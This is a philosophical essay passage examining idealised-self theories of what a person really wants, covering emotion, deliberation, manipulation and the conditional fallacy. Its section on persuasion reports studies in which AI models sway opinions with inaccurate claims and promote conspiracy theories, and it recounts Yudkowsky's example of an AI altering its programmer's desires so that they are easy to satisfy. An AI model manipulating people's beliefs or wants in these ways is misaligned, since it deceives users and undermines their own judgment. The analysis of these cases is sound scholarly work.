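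Some well-known findings about hunger have not held up. MinnPost (2013) reported a study in which hungry shoppers selected 23 per cent more high-calorie foods than shoppers who had first eaten crackers. The journal retracted it in 2018, and The Washington Times (2018) reported that Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, could not vouch for the results because it had no access to the original data. An earlier experiment, often cited as evidence that hunger makes people take more risks, had found that people who smelled freshly baked cookies became less sensitive to risk. Festjens, Bruyneel and Dewitte, in *An appetite for risk?*, tried to reproduce the increase in risk-taking once with food and once with money, and failed both times. But Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found that hunger makes people more inclined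 to take a smaller reward now over a larger one later, even when the reward is not food. It is fairly safe to conclude that hunger distorts people's predictions about snacks. These experiments do not test the much larger claim that terror distorts Ernesto's view of his whole future in the same way.

### What a calm person can miss

If the gap runs both ways, people also misjudge other states when they are calm. Read and van Leeuwen mention an experiment in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. A woman expecting her first child may calmly decide against pain relief, tell the midwife to ignore anything she says later, and then beg for pain relief in labour. Her earlier choice was calmer, but she made it without knowing what the pain would be like. A calm person can also misjudge what he is able to do when upset. A squash player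 may imagine himself shaking hands after a defeat, when he would be angry enough to hit his opponent.

Fear can also help people notice things. Van Boven and colleagues explain that emotions change what people attend to and remember, and that someone in a different emotional state finds this shift in attention hard to imagine. A frightened climber may notice loose snow that a relaxed companion missed. But she may also mistake harmless shadows for danger, so her fear is a reason to check the slope but doesn't settle whether it is safe.

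Some emotions are part of caring about something. If we imagine a widower without his grief to work out what he would like done with his wife's letters, we may be imagining a man who cares less about her. A clerk who finds that her employer is cheating migrant workers may be willing to risk her job while she is angry, and decide a month later that it isn't worth the trouble. She may have become more sensible or stopped caring about the workers. Van Boven and colleagues note that anger makes people surer of their conclusions and readier to act, which would help the clerk but would also help someone who wants to commit murder. Carlsmith asks why the idealised self should choose when calm instead of when emotional, and says that the facts alone don't answer the question.

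Low mood can also pass for calm. A severely depressed man may speak slowly, show no agitation, and say that he would rather not have treatment. If calm means the absence of strong emotion, he may appear calm. If his depression has lasted for years, it isn't a passing state in the ordinary sense either. He also may not disown it, because his bleak view of the future may seem accurate to him.

### Disowning an emotion

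A defender of the calm chooser can reply that calm means removing only the states whose influence the person would disown. On this reading, the widower keeps his grief and the clerk keeps her anger, but the smoker who hates his craving loses it. This is the most plausible of the three meanings because it doesn't assume that feeling less is better. But people may disown a state at one time and accept it at another, so a helper needs to know when to ask.

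Before labour, the woman said to ignore any request she might make for pain relief, but during labour she disowns that instruction. If she is asked again a week later, she is calm and has felt the pain, but she may no longer appreciate how badly she wanted relief. Read and van Leeuwen point out that people reconstruct their past desires partly from their present ones. Choosing the best state for judging the others would require another judgment, which would also have to be made in some state.

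Fred's case is easier because he seems to disown his hatred even while he feels it. He tells people that Steve hurts others, apparently because he cannot accept hatred as his reason. A smoker who curses his craving as he lights up is similar. A helper could discount an emotion only if the person disowns it both while feeling it and afterwards. This rule covers Fred and the smoker, but it doesn't help with someone who sees nothing wrong with an emotion until it has passed.

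People can also disown the wrong things. A man brought up to believe that loving other men is sinful may disown his love calmly, sincerely and for decades. If the helper removes that love, the idealised self will choose a life without the relationships the actual man most wants. Carlsmith illustrates the general problem with a woman who feels a sadistic desire for her colleague to suffer and wishes she did not. He observes that both are desires, and that it is not obvious why her wish to be rid of the sadistic desire should take priority. If the helper keeps the ashamed man's love because he would stop disowning it if better informed, the helper can no longer use what he disowns now to decide which emotions to remove. The helper must first work out what he would think with more knowledge.

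### Deciding while distressed

Doctors face a practical version of the problem when a distressed patient refuses treatment. They must judge whether she has decision-making capacity, the ability to make this particular decision for herself. If she does, her decision normally stands, however unwise it looks; otherwise, someone else decides for her. Many clinicians use a model developed by Paul Appelbaum, Thomas Grisso and colleagues, which requires four abilities but doesn't require the patient to be calm. She must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant facts, accept that they apply to her, and reason about what the options mean for the things she cares about.

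Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, describes two patients who pass this test but, she thinks, should not. Donna is an artist in her fifties with diabetes. She became depressed after losing one leg, but recovered with treatment and went on to enjoy her life. She goes willingly into hospital to have the other leg amputated, and while she is there her husband tells her that he is leaving her for someone else. She then refuses everything except comfort care, including routine antibiotics, and dies of an infection. Terence has had anorexia for two years. He knows that he is ill and may starve, but says he would rather die than gain weight, and he does die.

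Waiting for calm might have saved Donna, because her shock would probably have passed. It would have helped Terence less, because he could have calmly repeated his preference every day until he died. Nothing he says suggests that he disowns it.

Hawkins argues that disqualifying patients because emotion has shaped their choices would leave too many people unable to decide for themselves, and she adds that emotions "are not always bad forces". She would instead keep the four abilities and find a patient who has them incapable only if two further conditions both hold. There must be good evidence that the patient is making a serious mistake about her own interests, judged by what would make her happy, what she cares about and what she would suffer. She must also have a condition known to make such mistakes more likely than usual. Hawkins thinks Donna plausibly meets the first condition because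 she has close friends, work she loves and a history of recovering from depression. The case would be less clear if she had struggled all her life with depression that no treatment relieved. Likewise, some people who have had severe anorexia for many years have little chance of full recovery and report a poor quality of life, so refusing treatment may not be a clear mistake for them.

This approach is based on how Donna's life would probably go if she lived, so it doesn't require asking whether she disowns her grief or what she would choose without it. It therefore tests her interests, which can differ from her volition. Hawkins accepts that patients who can look after their own interests may choose against them, for example to spare their families a burden. Donna's likely gratitude afterwards is also weaker evidence than it seems, since people can become content with lives they had good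 reason to refuse.

Hawkins would have several trained assessors justify their verdict to one another. If they could not agree that a patient with all four abilities was making a serious mistake, her refusal would stand, even if she gave it while still in shock.

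## What counts as deliberating

A calm person who knows every relevant fact still has to deliberate. Carlsmith describes Cindy, who tries to raise average utility, roughly the average well-being in a population. She may have all her facts right but not have noticed what her principle implies. For example, if everyone alive is in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony raises the average. Once she saw implications like this, she would switch to raising total utility.

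Besides tracing consequences, deliberation can reveal inconsistencies. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Giovanni thinks it wrong to save an expensive suit rather than a drowning child. He also thinks it permissible to buy such a suit when the money could have saved a distant child, but he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases, so he can't consistently hold all three opinions.

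The hardest part of deliberating is settling conflicts between things a person values for their own sake. A nurse may know exactly what would happen if she took a post in a refugee camp and if she stayed with her dying father, and value both the work and the time with him for their own sake. Two people who carefully trace the consequences of the same principle should reach the same result, but we have no similar reason to expect two nurses in her position to agree, or to think that one of them must have made a mistake if they don't.

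### Breaking Francene's circle

Carlsmith gives the example of Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she holds a ticket to Los Angeles, she will pay a little to swap it for San Francisco, a little more to swap that for New York, and a little more to swap back to Los Angeles. She ends up with the ticket she started with and less money. Carlsmith supposes that if she thought about this, she would settle on ranking New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third.

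Consistency gives her a reason to leave the circle, but no reason to choose that order. Each of these three rankings keeps two of her preferences and gives up one:

- New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles gives up her preference for Los Angeles over New York.
- San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York gives up her preference for New York over San Francisco.
- Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco gives up her preference for San Francisco over Los Angeles.

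The other three rankings are just as consistent, though each requires her to give up two of her preferences. She could also decide that she likes all the cities equally, or keep her circular preferences and refuse to pay for any more swaps.

A helper might suggest that she drop her weakest preference, which is sensible if she only slightly prefers Los Angeles to New York. But suppose she likes New York for its museums, San Francisco for its hills and Los Angeles for its weather, and thinks about a different one of these each time she compares two cities. To rank all three, she has to decide how much museums matter compared with weather. She is then in the nurse's position, with less at stake. If her preferences were still circular after she had thought for as long as she liked, Yudkowsky would call the result muddle.

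Giovanni has a similar choice. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would drop his view that the two cases are alike. Someone else with the same three opinions might instead forgo the suit and send the money.

The best-known description of how people make such choices is reflective equilibrium, a term that John Rawls made famous. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles, and revises whichever they trust less until the two fit together. They can reject a principle because it conflicts with a strong judgment about a drowning child, or give up a prejudice because it conflicts with a good principle. The method doesn't specify how much weight to give a simple principle compared with a strong intuition. Giovanni might donate if he cared mainly about simplicity, or keep looking for a difference between the two children if he cared mainly about his intuitions.

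Someone deliberating about what to value could try using the standards that work in science. Physicists have reason to prefer simple theories if the truth about nature is often simple, and they can test the theories' predictions. Carlsmith asks why this preference should carry over to questions about what to value if those questions have no independent truth to test the answers against.

### Insight and manipulation

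Deliberating usually involves considering new arguments, and some of them may change what a person wants without improving their judgment. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who learns that it would convert her too. The novel contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. She could see it as brainwashing or as a more compelling picture of how to live. Carlsmith points out that she would take the second view after reading it, so her later opinion can't be used to decide whether her idealised self should read it.

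One test he considers is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could convince his audience of anything fails this test, and so does a pattern of flashing pixels that could implant any belief. The test makes good sense on the evidential reading, where Fred already has a volition for deliberation to find. If the orator could have convinced Fred of the opposite, his success is no evidence of what Fred wants, just as a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees gives no evidence of the temperature. The reasoning is weaker on the defining reading, because then Fred has no existing volition for the orator to get wrong.

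The test also counts too much as manipulation. People become attached to the town they grew up in and would have become just as attached to a different one. Few of them would call their love of home the result of manipulation, or want a helper to ignore it.

The egoist novel passes the test because it affects the reader through its content. A novel in praise of stamp collecting would not have had the same effect. So the test does not rule out the influence that the altruist most distrusts, and Carlsmith worries that the content of other ideas could let them take over a mind in the same way.

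The bliss machine is harder to classify. If its content is the experience of bliss, its users come to prize it because of its content. But the machine could presumably deliver the same bliss while its users counted blades of grass, and they might then come to prize counting grass. If the content is the activity paired with the bliss, the machine would work with almost any content. Rewarding the brain isn't enough to rule the machine out, since travel and romantic love do that too.

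### What changes people's minds

Whether an argument would change the person's mind is a simpler test of its quality, but a flawed one, as recent experiments on AI persuasion show. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI or a human tried to persuade people to adopt a position on UK policy in a text conversation. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions.

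That lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at roughly human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, human and AI, the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Whether an argument changes someone's mind is therefore a poor test of whether it is good, since by that test a false claim would be about as good as a true one and the AI could improve its case by writing faster.

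A more innocent explanation for part of this, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not rule out, is that a long list of claims is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular reader. That would explain why quantity helps, but not why accuracy matters so little.

An AI can also push people in opposite directions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. With a model that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against, although about nine in ten of the theories were false.

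One participant, talking to an ordinary version of the model, began 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. After the model argued for the theory, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. It fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation that corrected the false claims in the first. A helper predicting what this person would believe after deliberating could reach at least two answers, depending on which conversation the helper imagined.

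A defender of the counterfactual question can reply that an idealised self would know which claims were false. The same experiments partly support this reply. Telling the AI to use only accurate claims cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, while it remained about as good at arguing against them. But even with that instruction, the AI raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average. Knowing which claims were false would also help little with the egoist novel, which contains no falsehoods.

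Another reply is that good arguments have lasting effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An idealised self who waited a year would therefore escape much of this influence. But people can also forget good arguments, and someone who had become an egoist or an addict might stay one for life.

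People may also change their minds without weighing any argument. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett), participants considered everyday moral dilemmas and then received advice. They rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones, but found both equally persuasive. In another experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. So if we predict Fred's volition by imagining what he would say after talking with a wise adviser, we may be predicting only that he would take the adviser's word for it.

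### The murder pill

The pill that makes someone want to kill is a clearer case, because it offers no reasons. Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) explains why taking it would not make killing right. By "right" he means a particular standard that covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and many other things that he could not write down. Judging a situation by this standard doesn't involve checking what the judge currently wants, so changing the judge's brain doesn't change the answer.

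Yudkowsky explains the difference with two calculators in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). One calculates 2 + 3 and can get it wrong. The other calculates what it will display when someone presses those keys, so any number it displays is correct. An AI whose goal is to give its programmer whatever he wants treats him like the second calculator. If he wants something scarce, the AI can alter him so that he strongly wants something common, such as iron atoms, and then supply plenty of it. Yudkowsky considers forbidding the AI to modify the programmer, but talking to people also modifies them, so the AI could not talk to him.

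The same difficulty limits what the pill example can prove. Deliberation is pointless unless it can change Fred's mind, so his volition cannot simply be whatever he values beforehand. Yudkowsky allows for this by including in the standard both the arguments that would sway Fred if he heard them and what counts as an argument. Yudkowsky can then dismiss the pill because, by Fred's present standards, swallowing it does not give him a reason.

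This lets people be wrong about their own values. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Bob, who regards some influences on his thinking as valid and others, including his Christian upbringing, as invalid. Bob opposes abortion and believes that this follows from the considerations he still accepts, but his upbringing is distorting how he weighs them. He has made a mistake by his own standards, and a helper could in principle show him where.

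In the discussion of that essay, a reader objected that a powerful AI could convince a person of just about anything. One reply was that extrapolation has to mean more than whatever a superintelligence can talk someone into. Bob's distinction between valid and invalid influences is one way to narrow the meaning. It works well for pills, which almost everyone would call invalid, but less well for the novel. The altruist accepts books and true statements as valid influences but also objects to becoming an egoist, so her present standards conflict over whether the novel's influence is valid.

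If the answer depends on what the unaltered person would choose, someone also has to decide when the alteration began. After taking the pill, Fred could use the same reasoning to refuse an antidote, since he would now judge by a standard that favours killing. A helper who first met him then would need a reason to consult the earlier Fred. The reason could be that Fred never agreed to take the pill, but he never agreed to his upbringing either. If the helper excluded every influence Fred hadn't agreed to, very few of his values would remain to consult.

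### Who chooses the procedure

Somebody has to decide which changes count as deliberation and which as tampering. Carlsmith considers making this decision without reference to the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by the attitudes they would have if idealised.

If the standard were independent of the person, Fred could be wrong about how to think. Carlsmith finds full information the most compelling candidate, because someone who had it would have learned everything there is to learn from the world. But if the facts the nurse already has don't settle how to weigh refugees against her father, it is hard to see how more facts would. The procedure needs further rules, and those rules can favour one answer over another. Some writers imagine many copies of a person who argue, bet, trade and vote until they settle on what to value. The copies would need a voting system, and Carlsmith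 doubts that anyone can identify the best one without first making some judgments about what matters.

Even the surroundings could affect the result. Suppose the rest of the world stands still while Fred deliberates, so nobody needs his help. He might come to care more about designing a perfect future and less about relieving suffering now. It isn't obvious whether the quiet would have corrected his values or weakened them.

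Letting people deliberate by whatever procedure they already favour avoids imposing anyone else's judgments on them. Yudkowsky partly takes this approach when he describes people being more who they wished they were. But people can be as undecided about how to deliberate as they are about what to do. Telling them to use their preferred method is then like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting system to vote on one. Most people have no settled plan for working out their values, and the one they came up with might depend on trivial circumstances, such as the weather that day.

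Carlsmith's doubt about the woman who disowns her sadistic desire applies here too, since it isn't obvious why someone's opinions about procedure should overrule the other things they care about. In practice, people also revise their opinions about procedure in light of those other things. If someone's favourite method implied that they should stop loving their children, they would probably doubt the method. Fixing the procedure by their present attitudes leaves no room for that doubt. Someone might also favour a procedure that locks in their current beliefs before they learn much, or might agree to look at the flashing pixels.

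A helper who wants to know which procedure an idealised person would choose must first idealise that person, which itself requires a procedure. It is therefore circular to reply that people who choose a bad procedure wouldn't choose it if they were better informed and had thought about it more. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select.

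Far too many procedures would qualify if the helper looked instead for one that anyone who went through it would endorse afterwards. Suppose that brainwashing makes Fred care only about making paperclips. He would then approve of the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips. The altruist who becomes an egoist may be just as grateful for the novel. Their approval comes from the values that the process gave them, so they would approve whether it had improved their judgment or wrecked it. Disapproval would be more informative. If a thousand years of thought led Fred to conclude that thinking for so long ruins people's judgment, that would be a reason to distrust the procedure, though also a reason to distrust his conclusion.

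### When to stop

Carlsmith tries combining actual and idealised attitudes, and finds that he always wants one more check. In his example, what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may take a step in their reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. He asks why not require a hundred copies, a billion years or another layer of checking. He pictures an endless army of copies who can never move because they are always waiting for more supervisors.

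The copies are imaginary, so computing power doesn't limit their number. But the procedure is supposed to define the right answer, and any longer procedure might correct a mistake in it. If ten copies gave one answer and a hundred gave another, nothing in the definition would explain why the ten copies' answer should be final. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to simulate a person deliberating at length raises the same question of when to stop.

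The choice of number would matter less if every sufficiently long procedure gave the same answer. This isn't guaranteed, because considering the same arguments in a different order may lead to a different conclusion.

Another response is to require only a procedure that Fred would gladly defer to over his own hurried judgment, rather than one that defines what he wants. Ten copies of him thinking for a year might easily meet that standard, even if eleven would be slightly better. Similarly, people accept jury verdicts without believing that twelve, the usual number of jurors, is uniquely correct. Carlsmith separates this practical question of whether to defer from the stopping problem. It avoids the endless series of checks because the procedure only has to be better than the alternatives Fred actually has, not perfect.

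In return, Fred has to give up the reading on which the procedure defines what he wants. He loses little if he already has a volition, because a good procedure can still be evidence of it. If he doesn't, he is choosing an adviser, whose advice he may reasonably ignore. How much he should defer also depends on how sure he is to begin with. Someone who has no idea what to value can gain a great deal from a long deliberation, but someone with firm convictions could lose something they would have fought to keep.

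"Good enough" also depends on whose judgment we use. If we use Fred's present judgment, he may be glad to defer to a charlatan. The standard therefore shares some of the problems of using people's actual attitudes, though they are milder because Fred can withdraw his trust if the advice starts to look bad.

More deliberation may not make advice more trustworthy. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but who is not much cleverer than he is. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then lets the ghost copy itself, modify its own mind and build a whole civilisation. He would readily defer to the ghosts at first, but he would lose confidence in them as they became as alien as galaxy Joe. He might therefore prefer their advice after a hundred years to their advice after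 a million, even if the later ghosts had corrected every mistake the earlier ones had made.

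## Choosing for oneself or advising one's actual self

Even if a helper gets the idealising conditions right, asking what the idealised self would choose can give the wrong answer, because the idealised self doesn't need the same things as the actual person. Suppose a tenant gets a threatening letter from her landlord and wants to go to the library to find out whether he can evict her. If she were fully informed, she would already know and would stay at home. A helper who concluded that she didn't really want to go would be wrong.

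Calm and deliberation can remove needs too. A calm person doesn't need a walk to cool off, and someone who has finished deliberating doesn't need another week to think. Idealising can also add wants that don't suit the actual person. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, borrows an example in which the fully informed self has a refined palate and prizes expensive wines that taste just like cheap ones to the actual person. Buying the actual person the expensive wine would waste money.

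### The conditional fallacy

Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, described the general mistake. Philosophers often define a claim as true if and only if one thing would happen if another did. They commit the conditional fallacy when they overlook that making the if-clause true could change whether the claim is true.

The same fallacy can occur in definitions of character traits and physical properties. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, notes that annoyances can make a man irascible. If we defined an irascible man as one who would lose his temper after a day of insults, we might have to call a placid man irascible, because the insults would make him irascible. A definition of this kind can also exclude things it should include. Suppose we define a fragile thing as one that would break if struck, and a guardian spirit would toughen a certain thin glass the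 moment anything struck it. The glass is fragile now, but it doesn't meet the definition because it wouldn't break.

The tenant's case works like the glass. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, explains the problem for anyone who has a reason to gather information, and for the tenant it goes as follows:

1. The tenant wants to go to the library because she doesn't know whether her landlord can evict her.
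2. Suppose we define what she really wants as what she would choose if fully informed.
3. To apply the definition, we imagine her fully informed.
4. She now knows whether he can evict her, so she has nothing to look up and doesn't choose to go.
5. The definition therefore implies that the actual tenant doesn't really want to go.
6. But she does, because of the very ignorance that we removed in imagination.

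Robertson and Sobel discuss what people have reason to do, which differs slightly from what people want, but the same steps apply to both.

A defender of the chooser version could give the imagined tenant fewer facts. Robertson suggests that an idealised self may need only the facts that bear on the action in question. The tenant would learn that she could lose her home if she doesn't find out her legal position, but not what the law says. She would then choose to go to the library. But the helper has to know which facts to withhold. In the diamond case, the imagined Fred has to know where the diamond is, or he will choose the wrong box. If the choice is instead whether to pay a small fee to look inside the boxes, the helper must withhold that fact, because an imagined Fred who knew it would refuse to pay for a look that the actual Fred needs.

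Robertson also describes a case where even a little idealising is too much. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma seems to have an excellent reason to take it, but any version of her who could deliberate soundly would refuse, because the pill would cause that version the pain. The case is contrived, and Robertson is not certain that it is what it seems. Less extreme cases are common, though, because people who need help because they can't think clearly have idealised versions who can, and who therefore don't need the help.

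### Wanting something for someone else's situation

In the adviser version, the idealised self still knows everything, but the question is what she would want her actual self to do. Michael Smith, quoted by Sobel, distinguishes the world in which a person is fully rational from the world that this rational self is judging. The rational self has her wishes in the first world, but they are about what the actual person should do in the second. The tenant's informed self knows the law, so she has no need to go to the library. She can still want the ignorant tenant to go, because the tenant remains ignorant in the situation she is judging. Imagining an informed tenant therefore no longer removes the need for the trip.

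The two versions often agree, as they do at first for Railton's Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to have clear liquids, and would choose them for himself if he were equally dehydrated. The versions differ over what Lonnie should do to get better. Lonnie-Plus has no reason to ask a pharmacist what is wrong, but he would want Lonnie to ask. He might also want Lonnie to stay out of the café, where Lonnie would give in and order milk, though Lonnie-Plus could safely go in himself.

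Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, and this wording creates a small difficulty. Suppose Lonnie will leave his hotel only if he wants milk, and the one shop nearby has run out of milk but sells bottled water. Lonnie-Plus might then want him to want milk, since that would get him to the water, even though milk would be bad for him. Sobel raises this kind of problem and suggests asking instead what life the idealised self would want the actual person to have.

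The versions also disagree in an example that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. If he were calm and rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he walked over while this angry, he would be unable to stop himself from hitting the man. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) uses the example to defend the adviser version. An adviser who knew how angry he was would want him to leave the court and calm down. The chooser version gives bad guidance because it leaves out his anger, the main thing he has to deal with.

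Someone might object that the player still ought to shake hands, and that his temper is no excuse. Tubert replies that we wouldn't advise a friend to spread her wings and fly to work, however much time it would save. The reply is convincing if the player can't control himself. If he could control himself with effort but probably won't bother, it is less clear what the adviser should want. Sending him off the court prevents a broken nose, but it also treats his laziness as something he can't change.

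### What the adviser should leave alone

The adviser can't take everything about the actual person as given. If someone wants to drink from a glass of petrol because they think it's gin, an adviser who respected that want would be useless. But an adviser who ignored all of a person's wants would recommend Russian novels even to people who hate novels.

Tubert's solution is to separate wants that rest on other wants from wants that don't. The drinker wants what is in the glass only because he wants gin and thinks the glass contains it. The adviser can drop that want, since drinking petrol won't satisfy the wish for gin. The wish for gin doesn't depend on another want in the same way, so the adviser has to work with it. Lonnie's case depends on why he wants milk. If he thinks it will settle his stomach, the adviser can set the want aside. If he simply craves it, the craving still gives him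 some reason to drink milk, though a much weaker one than his reason to avoid getting sicker.

Tubert's distinction works well for mistakes about means, but it helps less with the squash player, whose rage may be as basic as a craving for pickles. The adviser is supposed to take both into account, but would normally help someone satisfy the craving and help the player get away from whatever is making him want to hit people. The distinction doesn't explain this difference. The adviser has to explain it by the player's other wants, such as keeping his friends and staying out of prison, and may have to weigh them against each other, which is what made deliberation so hard for the nurse.

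### The man who thinks he is James Bond

In *Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy* (1999), the philosopher Robert Johnson describes a man who ought to see a psychiatrist because he has the delusion that he is James Bond. The chooser version fails here too, because the man's fully rational self would have no delusion and so no need of a psychiatrist. The adviser version seems to do better, because his rational self could want his actual self to go. But the man can't act on the reason for going, which is that he is deluded. He doesn't accept that anything is wrong with him while he is sure he is Bond, and by the time he does, he is already recovering.

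Tubert quotes an earlier paper in which Johnson objects more generally that the idealised self can want the actual person to do something without anyone wanting to do it. The man who thinks he is Bond doesn't want to see a psychiatrist, and his rational self has no wish to see one himself, so it would be odd to say that the man really wants the appointment.

Sobel accepts that the adviser version has this result but doesn't think the result counts against it. He calls a reason fragile if a person would lose it by becoming an ideally sound deliberator, and he suspects that fragile reasons are common. His example is a food with a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. Someone who had tried it would recommend it to a version of himself who hadn't, but wouldn't order it again. Robertson replies that an ordinary person could be moved by hearing that the taste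 is unique and that he hasn't tried it. That seems right about food, but the reply doesn't extend to Bond, who would have to believe that he is not Bond in order to be moved by his reason.

Tubert answers Johnson by looking for a motive that the actual person already has. Someone who wants to be at the beach already has a want that taking the number 5 bus would serve, even if they don't know it's the quickest way there. The man who thinks he is Bond presumably wants to stay alive and keep his family, and the treatment his adviser recommends would help with both, even though he doesn't see how.

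But Tubert also holds that a consideration can't be a reason for someone unless they could recognise it and act on it in their actual circumstances. If the delusion prevents the man from recognising that he is ill, her account implies that his illness gives him no reason to see a psychiatrist, which is hard to believe. Her condition makes more sense in a theory of reasons, because she wants reasons to be able to explain actions. A helper inferring what the man wants doesn't need it, since the helper only needs to know what treatment would do for the things he cares about.

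His sister might get him to the clinic by telling him that the Secret Service has ordered a medical examination. His idealised self might want her to do this, but it would be strange to call it advice. Tubert discusses a similar example from Eric Wiland, in which a therapist who wants a couple to have more sex tells them to abstain. She thinks the therapist is manipulating the couple, because real advice addresses a person's reason. What the idealised self would want to happen can therefore differ from what it would honestly tell the actual person to do. A helper has to decide which to ask about, and only asking about honest advice rules out the sister's lie.

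### An adviser with its own tastes

An adviser also needs to care about the person it advises, and Shemmer points out that being informed and rational doesn't guarantee this. If someone's idealised self wanted a life of leisure for itself and a life of hard work for the actual person, we would suspect it of spite. We could require it to be benevolent, but benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is what theories like Railton's are meant to define. This is less of a problem for a helper who is trying to find out what a person wants and already has some evidence. The helper can imagine an adviser loyal to the person's known aims, though this gives no guidance where those aims are unclear.

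A well-meaning adviser may still want the person it advises to share its tastes. Shemmer imagines a gay man whose idealised self has tried a heterosexual relationship, come to prefer it, and developed a disgust for homosexuality. The idealised self understands that a heterosexual marriage wouldn't suit the actual man as he is now, so it wants him to start changing his desires rather than enter one.

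Shemmer's remedy is to allow advice only if the actual person could rationally accept it on learning where it came from, or if someone he had reason to trust could see its justification. This gives the man some protection, because the idealised self would have to justify its advice by more than its own disgust. But the remedy excludes some harmless advice. Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his idealised self has tried vanilla and likes it better. Shemmer argues that tasting vanilla caused the new preference without giving the idealised self any justification it could pass on, so it can't tell him to try vanilla, even though he would probably enjoy it. Shemmer takes this as evidence that the most coherent form of Railton's theory doesn't match our ordinary idea of a good life.

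### The pitying adviser

Sobel raised an objection in 1994 that crazy88 and their co-author apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. An idealised self that has got used to its own abilities might find the actual person's life so limited that it wishes that life ended. Someone who imagines surviving an accident with severe brain damage may feel the same about the life she would then have. Sobel worries that the idealised self would judge the actual life by how far it falls short of the idealised self's life, rather than by whether it is worth living for the person who has it. His objection doesn't assume that death is always bad for a person.

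One proposal is to have the idealised self consider what it would want if it were about to become the actual person. Railton's instruction to imagine being in the actual person's place is already close to this. The change deals with several earlier problems. An idealised self that was about to lose its refined palate wouldn't stock up on fine wine. One that was about to forget the law would want to go to the library or, better, to leave itself a note. The idealised self would also have a selfish motive to choose well, so we wouldn't need to make it benevolent.

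The proposal is less successful when the idealised self pities the actual self. A concert violinist who learned that she would wake up deaf tomorrow might say that she would rather not wake up. An idealised self about to lose most of its mind could dread the change even more, and might not be making any factual mistake. It could know that it would enjoy its breakfast the next day and regard that enjoyment as part of the horror. Although a man who lives like a contented pig enjoys his life, many people think that his earlier self would be right to want something better for him, so the idealised self's dread may not be mere prejudice.

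A more promising reply is to idealize the adviser less. Tubert describes the adviser as a wiser self who deliberates soundly about the question at hand but need not be fully rational. Unlike Galaxy Joe, a version of a tenant who knows a little more housing law has no better life from which to look down on the actual tenant. This reply works best for everyday decisions, because an adviser on whole lives may have to know what much better lives than the actual one are like.

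### An email at eleven at night

Nadia is tired when she gets a curt email from a colleague blaming her for a missed deadline. She doesn't know that their manager gave him the wrong date. She is too angry to write anything polite, and each draft is worse than the last.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is Nadia's decision? | Send a furious reply now and copy in the whole team. |
| What would her idealised self choose for itself? (chooser version) | Send two friendly lines now, explaining the mix-up over the date. |
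| What would her idealised self want the actual Nadia to do? (adviser version) | Send nothing tonight. In the morning, ask him which date he was given. |

If Nadia tried to follow the chooser version, she would have to explain a mix-up she doesn't know about in a tone she can't manage. The adviser's answer assumes she is alone. If a friend who knew about the wrong date were with her, her idealised self would want the friend to tell her, and she might then be calm enough to send the two friendly lines before going to bed.

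## Whether the question has one answer

Nadia's idealised self had one clear piece of advice for her, but other people's may not. Someone might choose differently depending on the order in which she heard the facts, even if she were equally calm and well informed each time. Whether she has a volition in that case depends partly on what makes it true that someone "would choose" something.

### The most similar situations

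Most philosophers start from an account that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis reworked in 1973. It says that C would have happened if A had, provided that C happens in the possible situations most similar to the actual one in which A happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that this is why adding a detail to the if-clause can reverse the answer. A runner who would win if she were an Olympic athlete might lose if she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, because her leg is sound in the most similar situations where she is an athlete. Similarly, a man might sell his house if he knew what it was worth, but keep it if he knew that and had also slept properly. A helper who works out what the man would choose if informed therefore can't assume that he would choose the same if informed and calm.

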